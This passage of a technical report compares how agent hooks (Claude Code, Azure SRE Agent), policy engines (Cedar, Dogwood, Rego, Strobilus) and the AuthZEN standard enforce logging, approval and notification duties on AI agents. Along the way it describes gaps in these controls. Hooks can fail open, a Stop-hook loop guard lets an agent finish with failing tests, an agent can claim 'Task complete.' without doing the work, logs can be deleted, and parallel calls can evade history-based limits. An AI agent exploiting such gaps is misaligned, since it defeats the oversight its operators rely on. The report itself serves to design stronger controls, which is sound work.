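Unix programs usually report failure with code 1, so a script written in the ordinary style lets the install through when the script fails. Crosley calls this the biggest trap in the system. Crosley also calls hooks the only layer of control that "guarantees anything", which is too strong for a hook with the default setting. Claude Code is guaranteed to try to run the script, whatever the model does, but if the script's path is mistyped, every install goes unlogged.

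With `onFailure` set to `"block"`, the logging hook works much like XACML's deny rule, since a missing or crashing script stops the install. But Claude Code treats exit code 0 as success, so if somebody replaced the script with one that did nothing, installs would go ahead without a log entry or a warning.

Background hooks, which run while the agent continues, give weaker protection because they cannot block anything if they fail. Anthropic suggests running a hook this way when it only writes a log or sends a notification, which are the two duties in the example. In a non-interactive run, Claude Code also kills any background hook still running when the session closes, so a nightly job could install a package and exit before the notification is sent.

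The configuration closely resembles a Ponder obligation, with an event, a condition and an action. It has no subject field because the platform always runs the hook. Unlike a Ponder obligation, a `PreToolUse` hook can make the install wait for the log entry. The logging hook is therefore a pre-obligation in practice, with the policy enforcement point (PEP) as the duty bearer. The notification hook is a post-obligation. It usually runs well within the ten minutes, but its `timeout` only limits how long the script may run. When the timeout expires, Claude Code stops the script and does not retry it.

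### Hooks that approve or override

A `PreToolUse` hook can also handle the company's approval requirement, including the choice of approver. In a non-interactive run, the hook can return `defer`, which ends the agent's turn and saves the pending install. The program that started the run can then ask a particular operator, wait for an answer and resume the session, which Claude Code keeps for 30 days by default. This would let the nightly maintenance job install packages with approval. Deferral works only if the agent makes a single tool call in that turn, and an ask rule for installs would still apply after the operator agrees.

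That last restriction reflects a general principle in Claude Code that a hook can add restrictions but cannot remove existing ones. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, deny rules apply even in bypassPermissions mode.

In Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems, hooks instead take precedence over the allow, ask and deny rules, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*. If a user-defined hook returns "allow", the agent skips those rules, including a global deny. Only administrators can create hooks, and the platform logs every override. Microsoft's own system hooks can still block the call, as can any user-defined hook that runs later.

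Suppose the company bans installs on payment servers but writes a hook that allows urgent security patches. In Azure SRE Agent, the patch is installed and recorded in the audit log, while Claude Code still blocks it. Azure's approach is more convenient in an emergency, but an auditor can't tell from the deny rules alone what the agent is unable to do. KAoS could make the same exception with a higher-priority permission, which its conflict checker could examine, whereas the hook puts the exception in a script.

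In Autonomous mode, Azure SRE Agent automatically approves any call that matches an ask rule. A hook that returns "ask" still pauses the call for a person, so a company that needs an operator's approval in that mode has to write a hook.

The two products also differ in which calls reach their logging hooks. Claude Code starts all matching hooks in parallel, so the logging hook runs even if another hook denies the install. Azure SRE Agent runs them in sequence and stops at the first "deny" or "ask", according to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, so a logging hook later in the sequence doesn't run.

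When an Azure agent hands work to a child agent, the child does not inherit hooks that an administrator attached only to the parent, so a company that wants to log every install has to define the hook globally. In Claude Code, hooks from settings files also run inside subagents.

Azure's hooks also fail open by default. Microsoft recommends setting `failMode` to `block` for security-critical hooks, because otherwise a crash silently removes the protection.

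### Blocking the finish

In the hooks so far, the platform carries out the duty. A `Stop` hook can leave the duty with the agent and keep it working until it complies. Crosley gives an example that works like this:

1. The agent writes its closing message, and the hook runs the project's tests.
2. If the tests pass, the agent finishes.
3. If they fail, the hook blocks the finish and returns "Tests are failing. Fix them before finishing."
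4. Claude Code passes this to the agent as an instruction, and the agent continues.

The hook runs the tests itself, so the agent's duty is to repair the code. But to avoid an endless loop, the script exits without running the tests if a `Stop` hook has already made the agent continue. An agent whose code fails the tests once can therefore finish on its second attempt with the tests still failing.

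One of Anthropic's example hooks runs the tests whenever an agent tries to mark a task as completed, and blocks the change each time they fail. But an agent working alone could end its turn and leave the task open.

Without Crosley's check, Claude Code's own limit applies. After `Stop` hooks have made the agent continue eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next block. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that keeps trying to fix the code can stay in the loop, while one that only repeats that it has finished is allowed to stop on its ninth attempt. Azure SRE Agent allows three rejections by default if a language model does the checking. If a script does it, the only limit is the agent's total number of turns.

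A `Stop` hook can enforce a duty by blocking the agent from finishing. The duty to notify the officer after the install becomes a pre-obligation, which the agent must meet before it can finish. This is the closest these platforms come to placing a duty on the agent itself, although the hook cannot make the agent send the notice, let alone within ten minutes.

Claude Code also cannot always control how a turn ends, because `Stop` hooks do not run if the user interrupts the agent or an API error ends the turn. In those cases, a `SessionEnd` hook could alert somebody to a missing notice, but by default it has only 1.5 seconds to do so.

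If a `Stop` hook is broken, the agent can still finish, regardless of `onFailure`. Anthropic's reason is that the agent can't repair a hook that won't run, so blocking it from finishing would only trap it. A language model serving as a `Stop` hook can also mark a condition as impossible to meet, and Claude Code then lets the turn end. This is sensible for duties the agent lacks the means to perform, but it also means that a duty can be waived based on another model's output.

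### The "audit" decision and the automatic log

The Agent Policy Specification, a draft standard, makes auditing part of the policy. Its *Tool Call Policy* lets a policy engine return one of five decisions before a tool runs: allow, deny, redact, transform or audit. Redact and transform change the call's arguments. The draft's entry for audit does not specify what to record, who must record it, or whether the call may run if recording fails.

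Treating audit as a decision also creates a problem. The draft's example policies return a single decision for each call. If that is the general rule, a policy that returns "deny" for an install can't also return "audit", although refused installs are often the ones an auditor most wants to see. Dougherty and colleagues' model returns duties separately from the decision, so a policy can require logging whether it allows or denies the call.

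Azure automatically records every override, without a policy having to request it. An administrator cannot forget to turn the record on, but it covers only the events that Microsoft chose. With the audit decision, the company chooses which calls to record, and an auditor can find that choice in the policy. The draft's approach looks formally closer to an obligation, but the entry is more likely to appear in Azure's log.

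### Records of activity and records of discharge

A log of tool calls records activity. To show that somebody has discharged a duty, a record also has to identify the duty, the event that triggered it, the deadline and the evidence of performance. The install could leave several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entry from the `PreToolUse` hook | The agent requested the install | Whether the user approved it and whether it ran |
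| Entry from a `PostToolUse` hook | The command finished without an error | Whether anyone notified the officer |
| Exit code 0 from `notify-officer` | The program reported success | Whether the officer received the notice |
| "I have notified the security officer" in the agent's closing message | The agent wrote the sentence | Whether it sent anything |

The two kinds of record are the same for logging, since writing the entry fulfills the duty, but they differ for the notice. An auditor could search the log for installs with no notice within ten minutes, but would first have to know that the company required a notice. A gap in the log could also mean either that there was no install or that the hook crashed.

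A hook can produce weak evidence that an agent has done its work. One of Microsoft's example `Stop` hooks checks that the agent's response ends with "Task complete." In a demonstration, the agent answers "4", the hook rejects the answer, and the agent adds the missing words. The agent could write those words without having done the work.

The other example is an audit hook that runs after every tool call. It sends the tool's name to the hook log, then sends the agent the message "This tool call was recorded" without checking that the log kept the entry. An entry with only the tool's name wouldn't identify the package or the host. Microsoft also sets this hook to fail open.

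A company could build a proper discharge record from hooks. A `PreToolUse` hook would add the required notice to a list of outstanding duties, with the call's ID, and block the install if it couldn't record it. A later hook would remove the duty if the install never ran. After a successful install, `notify-officer` would mark the duty as discharged once the mail server had accepted the message. A `Stop` hook could keep the agent from finishing while any duty was outstanding, and a separate timer could report overdue ones. This design is close to the obligation manager that El Kateb and colleagues added to XACML, but the company would have to write and maintain it.

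The install log should be on a separate server. Claude Code's command hooks run with the user's full permissions, so unless a sandbox prevents it, the agent's shell commands could probably edit any file that the hook can write. An agent told to tidy up the host might delete the log, like the update agent that cleared the firewall logs in the Australian Signals Directorate's example. A hook that sends each entry to a web server avoids this problem, and it can block the install if the server doesn't respond.

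### The five questions

1. Who must act? The platform runs the hook, and the hook's code performs the duty. With a `Stop` hook, the agent must act before it can finish.
2. What triggers the duty? An event in the agent's work, such as a tool call, a failure or an attempt to finish. An administrator cannot set a hook to run ten minutes after an install, although a script could start a separate timer.
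3. What must that party do, and by when? Whatever the script, or the prompt for a model, specifies. The time limit applies to the hook's own run and sets no deadline for the duty.
4. Does the duty stand in the policy, or only in code? The settings contain the event, the pattern and the script's name. The duty itself is in the script.
5. What happens if nobody does it? By default, the action usually goes ahead. An administrator can make a hook that runs before a call fail closed. After a call, the most a hook can do is report the problem or halt the agent, and if a `Stop` hook breaks, the agent finishes.

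## Cedar and Open Policy Agent: policy engines without a duty construct

Each agent platform has its own format for hooks and approval rules, so a company that runs many kinds of agent may prefer to keep its rules in one general policy engine, a policy decision point (PDP) that any application can consult. Two popular engines are Cedar, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Open Policy Agent (OPA), whose policy language is Rego, but neither has a construct for duties.

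### From web applications to tool calls

Both engines come from ordinary cloud software. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the language with an application for sharing to-do lists. Developers usually write access checks into an application's code, where mistakes are easy to make and hard for an auditor to find. Cedar moves these checks into separate policies.

A tool call fits the same form, since it has a requester, an action, a target and inputs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and their tools and checks each request against the company's policies. The gateway is the policy enforcement point (PEP), and Cedar makes the decision. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the controls have to sit outside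 both the agent and its tools because a language model can be tricked or mistaken.

Other agent products have followed. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives NVIDIA's reasons for adopting Cedar in its agent sandbox, including that a program can always work out how two policies differ. In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

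Developers can apply OPA to agents through AI SDK, a toolkit from the software company Vercel. AI SDK lets them supply a function that approves or denies each tool call, and its *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a package that replaces the function's rules with a Rego policy.

### Permit and forbid in Cedar

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests that match its conditions. If S is the set of policies that a request satisfies, Cutler and colleagues' rule for the decision is:

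Allow if permits(S) ≠ ∅ and forbids(S) = ∅; otherwise Deny

Suppose one policy permits maintenance agents to install packages and another forbids installs on payment servers. A maintenance agent's request to install a package on `web-01` satisfies only the permit, so Cedar allows it. The same request for `pay-03`, a payment server, satisfies both policies, so Cedar denies it. Cedar also denies any request that satisfies neither.

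The rule depends only on whether each set is empty, so the order of the policies doesn't matter. Cedar needs no equivalent of KAoS's priorities or XACML's combining algorithms. As in Claude Code, an exception to a ban has to be written into the ban itself.

Evaluating a Cedar policy has no side effects, so a policy cannot send a message, write to a file or change a stored value. Cedar returns only a decision and diagnostics, which list any errors and the IDs of the policies that determined the decision.

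Administrators can attach labels called annotations, such as `@advice("My advice")`, to a Cedar policy. According to Cedar's documentation, annotations have no effect on evaluation, but other software can read them.

### What the restrictions make possible

Cedar's restrictions allow a program to prove properties of policies. The program translates the policies into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether any request could make a formula true. To compare two versions of a policy set, the program checks whether they would decide any request differently. If they would, the solver produces an example.

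In Cutler and colleagues' to-do application, a rewritten rule was meant to stop interns from creating lists. A solver check showed that it also stopped them from seeing lists they already owned. The method always reaches an answer, misses no differences between policies and raises no false alarms. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the policies in the paper.

AgentCore runs this kind of analysis when an administrator attaches policies to a gateway. In one AWS example, a policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The permit can never take effect, and the analysis reports the conflict. For the install, an administrator could check that no request to change a payment server would succeed.

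Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, measured Cedar as 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds that an engine can safely evaluate Cedar policies from untrusted authors without a sandbox.

### Did the designers rule out duties?

AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives performance and understandability as the reasons Cedar excludes operations that change state. Without them, the engine can evaluate policies in parallel, and a reader can consider them in any order. AWS's article on AgentCore adds that general-purpose languages are too hard to analyse. Neither article mentions obligations, so any link between these goals and Cedar's lack of duties is an inference.

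The inference is only partly convincing. A policy could return "notify the security officer" as data without the side effect of sending the email. Dougherty and colleagues' function P returns a set of obligations without changing anything. Cedar already returns the IDs of all the permits that led to an Allow, so it could also return duties attached to them, and the order of the permits still wouldn't matter. A solver could probably compare those duties too, if they were fixed labels.

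Analyzability therefore explains why Cedar can't perform duties, but not why it can't return them. A more likely reason is that its designers intended it only to decide who may do what.

### The install in Cedar

This policy covers the company's three duties as far as Cedar can:

```
@duty("notify-officer within 10 minutes")
permit (
  principal in Group::"maintenanceAgents",
  action == Action::"install",
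  resource in HostGroup::"production"
)
when {
  context.operatorApproved &&
  context.logEntryExists
};
```

Approval is a condition on a permission, as in Ponder, and the log entry has become one too. The policy can't require anyone to write the entry, so it checks that the entry already exists. The application has to look this up before it asks for a decision. In AgentCore, the company could write an interceptor for this. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that an interceptor is a function that runs before the Cedar policy and can add information to the request.

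This workaround prevents unlogged installs, but it does not oblige anyone to write the log entry. If the entry is missing, no policy matches, so Cedar denies the install with diagnostics that list no policies and do not identify the problem. XACML, by contrast, can report which attribute is missing.

Putting the check in a ban instead, with `forbid` and `unless { context.logEntryExists }`, is less safe. If the application forgets to supply that value, the policy produces an error, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores policies with errors. Any other policy that permits the install then lets it through unlogged. In the version above, the same error removes the permission, so the install fails closed. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake, but using it is optional.

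The notice appears only in the annotation, which Cedar ignores. The application could look up the annotations of the policies that determined the decision and send the notice, but Cedar doesn't require it to do so or record whether it did.

### Checking the agent's history

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose conditions can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls. AgentCore supports it, and the gateway records the calls. If the company gave the agent a logging tool, this policy would check that the agent had used it. The format follows an example in AWS's *Temporal policies*, in which a share sale requires an earlier approval:

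```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"HostTools___install",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"AuditTools___write_entry"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.host: context.input.host,
    input.pkg: context.input.pkg,
    output.saved: true
  }
};
```

Before the agent can install a package on a host, it must now successfully call the logging tool with the same host and package. This is close to a duty on the agent itself, although the agent can avoid it by not installing. One log entry also covers every install of that package on that host for the next hour.

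Dogwood could also penalize a missed notice by refusing further installs until the agent sends it. But the history covers only one session, so a new session would start with no record of the missed notice, and whoever calls the gateway supplies the session ID.

Parallel calls are another weakness. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three simultaneous $2,000 transfers that pass a $5,000 limit because the policy counts only completed transfers. An agent could similarly start several installs before the first appeared in the history as finished.

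Dogwood provides clearer evidence of a trade-off than Cedar does. Policies with temporal conditions lose Cedar's automated analysis, and InfoQ reports that AWS built Dogwood as a separate language for this reason. But AWS gave up that analysis to support conditions on the past. Rules about what must eventually happen are only on Dogwood's roadmap. Even if AWS adds them, a gateway that can only block calls cannot make an agent send a notice.

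### The install in Rego

A Rego rule can return a list, an object or any other structured value, so an author can simply add duties to the result. With AI SDK, the install policy could look like this:

```rego
package agent.call

decision := {
  "decision": "requires-approval",
  "reason": "Install on a production host",
  "obligations": [{"do": "notify-officer", "within_minutes": 10}]
} if {
  input.tool.name == "install"
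  logged
}

decision := {
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "Call write_log for this install first"
} if {
  input.tool.name == "install"
  not logged
}

logged if {
  some message in input.messages
  some part in message.content
  part.type == "tool-result"
  part.toolName == "write_log"
  part.output.value == {
    "saved": true, "host": input.args.host, "pkg": input.args.pkg
  }
}
```

AI SDK gives the policy the full history of the run, so `logged` can look for an earlier call to the logging tool. If there isn't one, the model receives the reason for the refusal and can correct the omission. If there is one, `requires-approval` pauses the run until a person answers. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so it has no equivalent of this pause.

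AI SDK's package uses only the decision and the reason, so it would discard the `obligations` field. After approval, the install would go ahead with no notice and no error.

A developer could fix this by calling OPA directly from code that reads the obligations, denies the install if it doesn't recognize one, and otherwise queues the notice before returning the decision. This would reproduce XACML's deny rule by hand, but only as a convention between the policy's author and one developer. Another application could load the same policy and ignore the duty.

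Logging each decision is easier, and the policy doesn't have to mention it. An OPA server can send a record of every evaluation to a remote service. AI SDK also offers an `onDecision` callback, but it doesn't wait for the log to be written and discards any errors. A developer who wants the tool call to wait for the log has to write that into the approval function.

Cedar denies a request that no policy covers, while AI SDK allows a call that no Rego rule matches, unless the policy's author adds a default that denies it. But if OPA fails, AI SDK blocks the call.

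### Letting the engine update its own records

*Strobilus* (Baldo, Di Gianantonio and colleagues, 2026), presented at SACMAT, an academic conference on access control, describes a gap in policy languages without side effects. A policy may need to count requests or remember past ones, but it can't update that information, so developers have to do so in application code. This mixes policy and code, which engines like Cedar were meant to end. The paper proposes adding the missing updates to Cedar.

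They reject XACML's obligations as a solution because XACML leaves both the meaning and the execution of a duty to the application, which makes formal verification nearly impossible.

In Strobilus, an administrator writes `on allow` and `on deny` clauses next to the Cedar policies. The engine runs the matching clause after it decides on a request and before the policy enforcement point (PEP) enforces the decision. A clause can change only the data that Cedar's policies read. One example gives each user a limited number of free requests and subtracts one each time the engine allows a request.

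For the install, Strobilus could make each approval valid only once and record that the agent owes a notice:

```
on allow {
  if (action == Action::"install") then {
    updateAttribute(resource, "approvedPackage", "");
    updateAttribute(principal, "noticeOwed", true);
  } else {
    if (action == Action::"notifyOfficer") then {
      updateAttribute(principal, "noticeOwed", false);
    }
  }
}
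```

A Cedar policy would then permit an install only if the host's approved package matched and the agent owed no notice. This solves the problem of reusable approvals in Ponder's voting example. It also provides the penalty Xu and Fong proposed, without an obligation manager.

However, the engine updates its records when it allows an action, before the action runs. It clears the obligation to send a notice when it allows the agent to send it, even if the mail server then fails. It also records an obligation for an install that it allowed but that never finished.

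These clauses are obligations in the sense used here, but the engine is the duty bearer and can only edit its own data, so it can't notify anyone.

Baldo and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to show that a correctly typed program either produces a decision and valid data, or fails because it refers to something that doesn't exist. Every program also terminates. Tools for analysing the stateful policies remain future work.

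In a test with the same to-do application, retrieving or updating a list took 0.7 to 0.9 milliseconds with Strobilus and 3.8 to 3.9 with Cedar alone. The Cedar version was slower mainly because it converted the application's data into Cedar's format for every request, while Strobilus kept the data inside the engine. The test therefore shows that the updates needn't slow a system down, but not that obligations make it faster. The researchers suggest agents as a promising use but warn that several agents working at once could read or write inconsistent data.

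### Engines and formats that keep obligations

Duties have not disappeared from current engines. Axiomatics still supports them through ALFA, the shorthand for XACML.

OpenTDF, an open-source platform for controlling access to encrypted data, handles obligations differently. An application that requests a decision can list up to 50 obligations it can fulfil. If the user is entitled to the data, OpenTDF checks this list against the obligations that apply. For example, if a policy requires a watermark on a document, an application that can't add one doesn't list that obligation, and OpenTDF refuses access.

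This moves XACML's deny rule from the PEP to the PDP, and it works if the application lists its capabilities accurately. But the list shows only what the application can do, not whether it added the watermark.

Docs.rs' *Enum Obligation* describes a small policy engine with partial support for obligations. The engine can attach an audit, rate-limit or custom obligation to an Allow decision. Its initial version records audit obligations but does not enforce the other two types.

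Agent Policy, a draft separate from the Agent Policy Specification, defines a common format for decisions about agents. It leaves the rule language open, so a company could use it with Cedar or OPA. A decision can carry binding obligations and optional advice, as in XACML. Examples include redacting fields before an export, requiring a second reviewer before publication, and deleting stored data after a set time. Software that receives a decision must enforce the decision's obligations before running, exporting, displaying or storing anything.

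The draft also specifies approval in more detail than the coding agents do. An approval request must name the required approver, an expiry time and a default action if nobody answers. The company could therefore name an operator as the approver instead of whoever is running the session, though the operator would still have no stated duty to reply.

Agent Policy is only at version 0.1.0. It recommends the obligations field but doesn't require it, and its core objects include no general record that someone has fulfilled a duty. If the company used Cedar underneath, it would also have to write an adapter to add the duties, because Cedar's decision contains none.

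### The five questions

| Question | Cedar and Dogwood | Rego with AI SDK | Strobilus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody, unless an application acts on annotations | Whoever the returned object names, if a developer's code reads it | The policy engine |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing; earlier events serve only as conditions | A tool call that matches the rule | An Allow or a Deny |
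| What must that party do, and by when? | An annotation can describe an act and a deadline, with no effect | Anything the author writes, with a deadline if the code supports one | Update policy data before the PEP enforces the decision |
| Does the duty stand in the policy, or only in code? | A label can stand in the policy, but code must give it meaning | The description is in the policy, and its meaning is in code | In the policy |
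| What happens if nobody does it? | A missing approval or log entry can block the install; a missed notice has no effect unless a later rule checks for it | AI SDK ignores the notice, and the install runs once approved | If the update causes an error, the engine denies the request |

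## AuthZEN: the 2026 standards debate over obligations and approvals

A policy enforcement point (PEP) written for Cedar cannot switch to OPA or an XACML engine without changes, because each engine returns decisions in a different format. AuthZEN is a standard interface that lets any PEP query any policy decision point (PDP). It comes from a working group at the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind the OpenID Connect sign-in protocol. The foundation's members approved version 1.0 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (Jordan, 12 January 2026).

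AuthZEN is not a policy language. The specification, Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, defines only the messages between the two components. For the install, the PEP would send this:

```json
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "maintenance-agent"},
  "action":   {"name": "install", "properties": {"package": "nginx"}},
  "resource": {"type": "host", "id": "web-01"}
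}
```

The response must contain a `decision`, which is either true or false. It may also contain a `context`, an open object for anything else the PDP wants to pass on. The specification lists obligations and advice among the possible contents, alongside reasons and instructions for a stronger login, but leaves their format and meaning to implementers. A PDP could therefore send this:

```json
{
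  "decision": true,
  "context": {
    "obligations": [{"id": "notify-officer", "within_minutes": 10}]
  }
}
```

This is a valid AuthZEN response, but the standard does not require the PEP to notify anyone.

### How obligations stayed out of version 1.0

The AuthZEN Working Group had discussed obligations since at least April 2024, and its *Meeting Notes 2024-0409* (2024) record several positions. Allan Foster preferred advice, because many applications already use it to ask for a stronger login, and thought that obligations would put a new burden on PEPs. George Fletcher wanted advice in the first version, with obligations optional. Eve Maler suggested treating obligations as extensions and perhaps requiring each PEP to declare which it would accept. Omri Gazitt, later an editor of the specification, liked this approach and wanted to limit the basic version to permit and deny.

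The group then planned a subgroup to add both constructs to the specification after the first implementer's draft. The AuthZEN Working Group's *AuthZEN Subgroup 1 (SG1) Charter* raises the concern, which Duan had also raised about XACML, that obligations can push decisions into the PEP and blur the line between the PEP and the PDP. The charter also mistakenly swaps the two terms, describing advice as mandatory for the PEP to enforce and obligations as optional. In the end, version 1.0 mentioned obligations only as an example of what `context` might contain.

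The subject came up again three days after version 1.0 was announced, when Fletcher said at a meeting that allow and deny were not enough in real-world scenarios, according to the AuthZEN Working Group's *Meeting Notes 2026-01-15* (2026). A week later, the proposed roadmap in the group's *Meeting Notes 2026-01-22* (2026) included an obligations profile, which Alex Babeanu, a product manager at the software company IndyKite, was to lead. By 11 March the group had a draft of version 1.1 with an obligations proposal to review, and Babeanu's *Thursday Meeting agenda + Pull requests* (2026) listed it for the next day's call.

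### What the proposal would require

On the call, participants suggested several duties that AuthZEN might standardize: human review, notifications, logging the user in again and cancelling all of a user's sessions (Tulshibagwale, 2026, *Call notes*). Human review and notifications would cover two of the company's three duties for the install. Roland Baum pointed out that not every PEP has a way to notify a manager, and wanted vendors and users to help define what each standard duty means.

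The participants disagreed about whether a denial can carry an obligation. Baum offered "terminate session" as an example, but later said that obligations made little sense after a denial. Fletcher was interested in a different case, where the PDP denies a request and sends the PEP the conditions for permitting it.

Only two of the six participants thought AuthZEN needed advice as well as obligations. Three days later, Babeanu argued in *Obligations and Advices* (2026) that advice was redundant because `context` can already carry optional information. Babeanu defines an obligation as an action that the PEP must perform whatever the decision. If the PEP can't perform the action, or the action fails, the PEP must change the decision to false.

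Babeanu's example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. If the PDP returns true with this obligation, the PEP must run the check and refuse access if the user fails it. If the PDP returns false, the PEP must still run the check, but the request stays denied.

The definition suits pre-obligations like this one. It doesn't work for the notice to the security officer, because the PEP can't deny an install that has already run. It also doesn't work for a duty to keep logs for no more than a certain number of days, which a participant named Michael had mentioned on the call. For such duties, AuthZEN would need something like XACML's looser "can and will" test.

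### Mandatory denial or negotiation

Gazitt (2026), in *Obligations and Advices*, replied that many uses of AuthZEN don't need obligations, so they belong in an optional profile. Gazitt also wanted the PEP and the PDP to tell each other what they support:

1. The PEP reads the PDP's published metadata to find out whether it supports obligations and requires PEPs to honour them.
2. The PEP states in its request that it understands obligations.
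3. The PDP returns its decision, with obligations if any apply.
4. The PEP honours them.

A public registry, which XACML never had, would define each obligation so that a PEP and a PDP from different vendors would interpret `notify-officer` the same way.

Babeanu accepted the profile and the metadata, and had already proposed an extensible list of standard obligations, but objected to the declaration in step 2. "There's nothing to negotiate," Babeanu wrote, because the PEP must deny whenever it can't interpret or carry out an obligation. The PDP can issue its obligations regardless of which PEP receives them.

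Gazitt had asked what should happen when the PEP does not recognize obligations. Suppose the company adds the notification obligation to its PDP, but one of its gateways still runs a PEP written for version 1.0. The gateway requests a decision on an install and receives `true` with the obligation in `context`.

Babeanu's rule does not help here, because whoever programmed the gateway had never seen it. Version 1.0 allows but does not require a PEP to reject a permit when it can't interpret something in `context`. Version 1.0 also has receivers ignore fields they don't recognize. The gateway would therefore probably run the install without notifying anyone or reporting an error. Later versions can't correct this, because Gazitt and colleagues allow them to add to version 1.0 but not to modify it.

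With negotiation, the PDP would detect that the gateway's request contains no mention of obligations. It could then return false, which blocks the install, or return true without the obligation, which lets the install run unreported. Gazitt did not choose between these and suggested that the choice might be a setting on the PDP.

| Situation | Babeanu's rule | Gazitt's negotiation |
|---|---|---|
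| The PEP predates obligations | Probably installs without notice | The PDP can tell, and either blocks the install or drops the duty |
| The PEP supports obligations but not this one | The PEP blocks the install | The PDP can tell if the PEP lists the obligations it supports |
| The PEP supports the duty, but the mail server is down before the install | The PEP blocks the install | Depends on what the profile means by "honours" |

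Negotiation is better for old PEPs, provided that the PDP denies requests from any PEP that doesn't declare support. OpenTDF already checks declared support this way. Mandatory denial is better for failures that nobody could have declared in advance, such as a broken mail server. The two rules are compatible, and a company that wants to rely on obligations needs both.

A company that runs all its own PEPs could manage without negotiation. Version 1.0 recommends that the PDP authenticate each PEP, so an administrator could configure the PDP to refuse installs requested through gateways that nobody has updated. This is harder when the PEPs belong to other companies, the situation a common standard is meant for.

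Neither approach proves that a PEP has carried out an obligation. AuthZEN assumes the PDP must trust the PEP, because the PEP enforces the decision.

### What became of the proposal

The last public mention of the proposal appears to be an item on the agenda for the working group's call on 26 March (Olivier, 2026, *Proposed agenda for March 26th, 2026*). As of December 2026, there is no sign that the group has adopted an obligations profile.

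On 15 June the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that two other profiles had become official working group drafts. The announcement doesn't mention obligations. The first profile maps tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, onto AuthZEN requests, so that a gateway can query a PDP about each call before the tool runs. The second, the Access Request and Approval Profile, covers what happens when an action needs approval first. McGuinness had published it as an individual draft in May.

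In March, human review was one of the candidate obligations. By June, Olivier, a co-chair of the group, was saying it belonged in the approval profile. Notifications, also a candidate, still have no standard form in AuthZEN.

### A denial that can lead to approval

*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a "requestable denial", in which the PDP returns false but adds an `access_request` object to indicate that the PEP may ask for approval. A separate role, the Access Request Service, handles the request and tracks its progress. The PDP can fill this role itself, or the company can use its existing approval software.

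For the install, suppose the PEP sends the request shown at the start of this section at 14:00. No operator has approved the install, so the PDP replies:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-71",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "operator_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-07T14:10:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The PEP must block the install, as it would after any other denial. If the install were on a payment server, the PDP would leave out `access_request`, and the PEP could not request approval. The PEP has ten minutes to submit the request, but the operator may take longer to respond.

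The PEP now submits an access request. It repeats the original details, identifies the denial and can add a justification:

```json
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "maintenance-agent"},
  "action":   {"name": "install", "properties": {"package": "nginx"}},
  "resource": {"type": "host", "id": "web-01"},
  "context":  {"business_justification": "Security update"},
  "denial": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-71",
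    "reason": "approval_required",
    "template": "operator_approval",
    "expires_at": "2026-12-07T14:10:00Z"
  }
}
```

The service must check that these details match the refused request. Otherwise a faulty or hostile PEP could get a refusal for a harmless package and then seek approval for a different one. If the service requires information that the PEP doesn't have, the PEP must not make it up. This rule is sensible when a language model may be writing the justification, though the service can't reliably detect violations.

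The service replies with a task handle, which is like a numbered ticket for the pending request:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-9f3c",
    "status": "pending",
    "status_endpoint": "https://pdp.example.com/access/v1/requests/task-9f3c",
    "expires_at": "2026-12-07T18:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

A real ID would be long and random so that nobody could guess it. The PEP can check the status from time to time or ask the service to notify it. Meanwhile, the agent can work on other servers. If the PEP restarts, another authorized copy can pick up the same task.

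At 15:20 the operator approves the install. The next time the PEP checks, it receives:

```json
{
  "task": {"id": "task-9f3c", "status": "approved"},
  "result": {
    "mode": "reevaluate",
    "approval": {
      "id": "approval-52",
      "approved_at": "2026-12-07T15:20:00Z",
      "approved_until": "2026-12-07T16:20:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The PEP still may not run the install. The value `reevaluate` means that it must ask the PDP again, this time with the approval attached:

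```json
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "maintenance-agent"},
  "action":   {"name": "install", "properties": {"package": "nginx"}},
  "resource": {"type": "host", "id": "web-01"},
  "context": {
    "approval": {
      "id": "approval-52",
      "approved_at": "2026-12-07T15:20:00Z",
      "approved_until": "2026-12-07T16:20:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The PDP looks up the approval and checks that it covers this agent, package and host. If the PDP and the service don't share records, the approval also has to carry proof that the PDP can verify, such as a signed value. The PDP then applies its current policy and answers:

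```json
{
  "decision": true,
  "context": {
    "approval": {
      "id": "approval-52",
      "approved_until": "2026-12-07T16:20:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The PEP runs the install only now. The approval was one input to an ordinary decision, much like the condition `context.operatorApproved` in the Cedar policy.

### If circumstances change before the install

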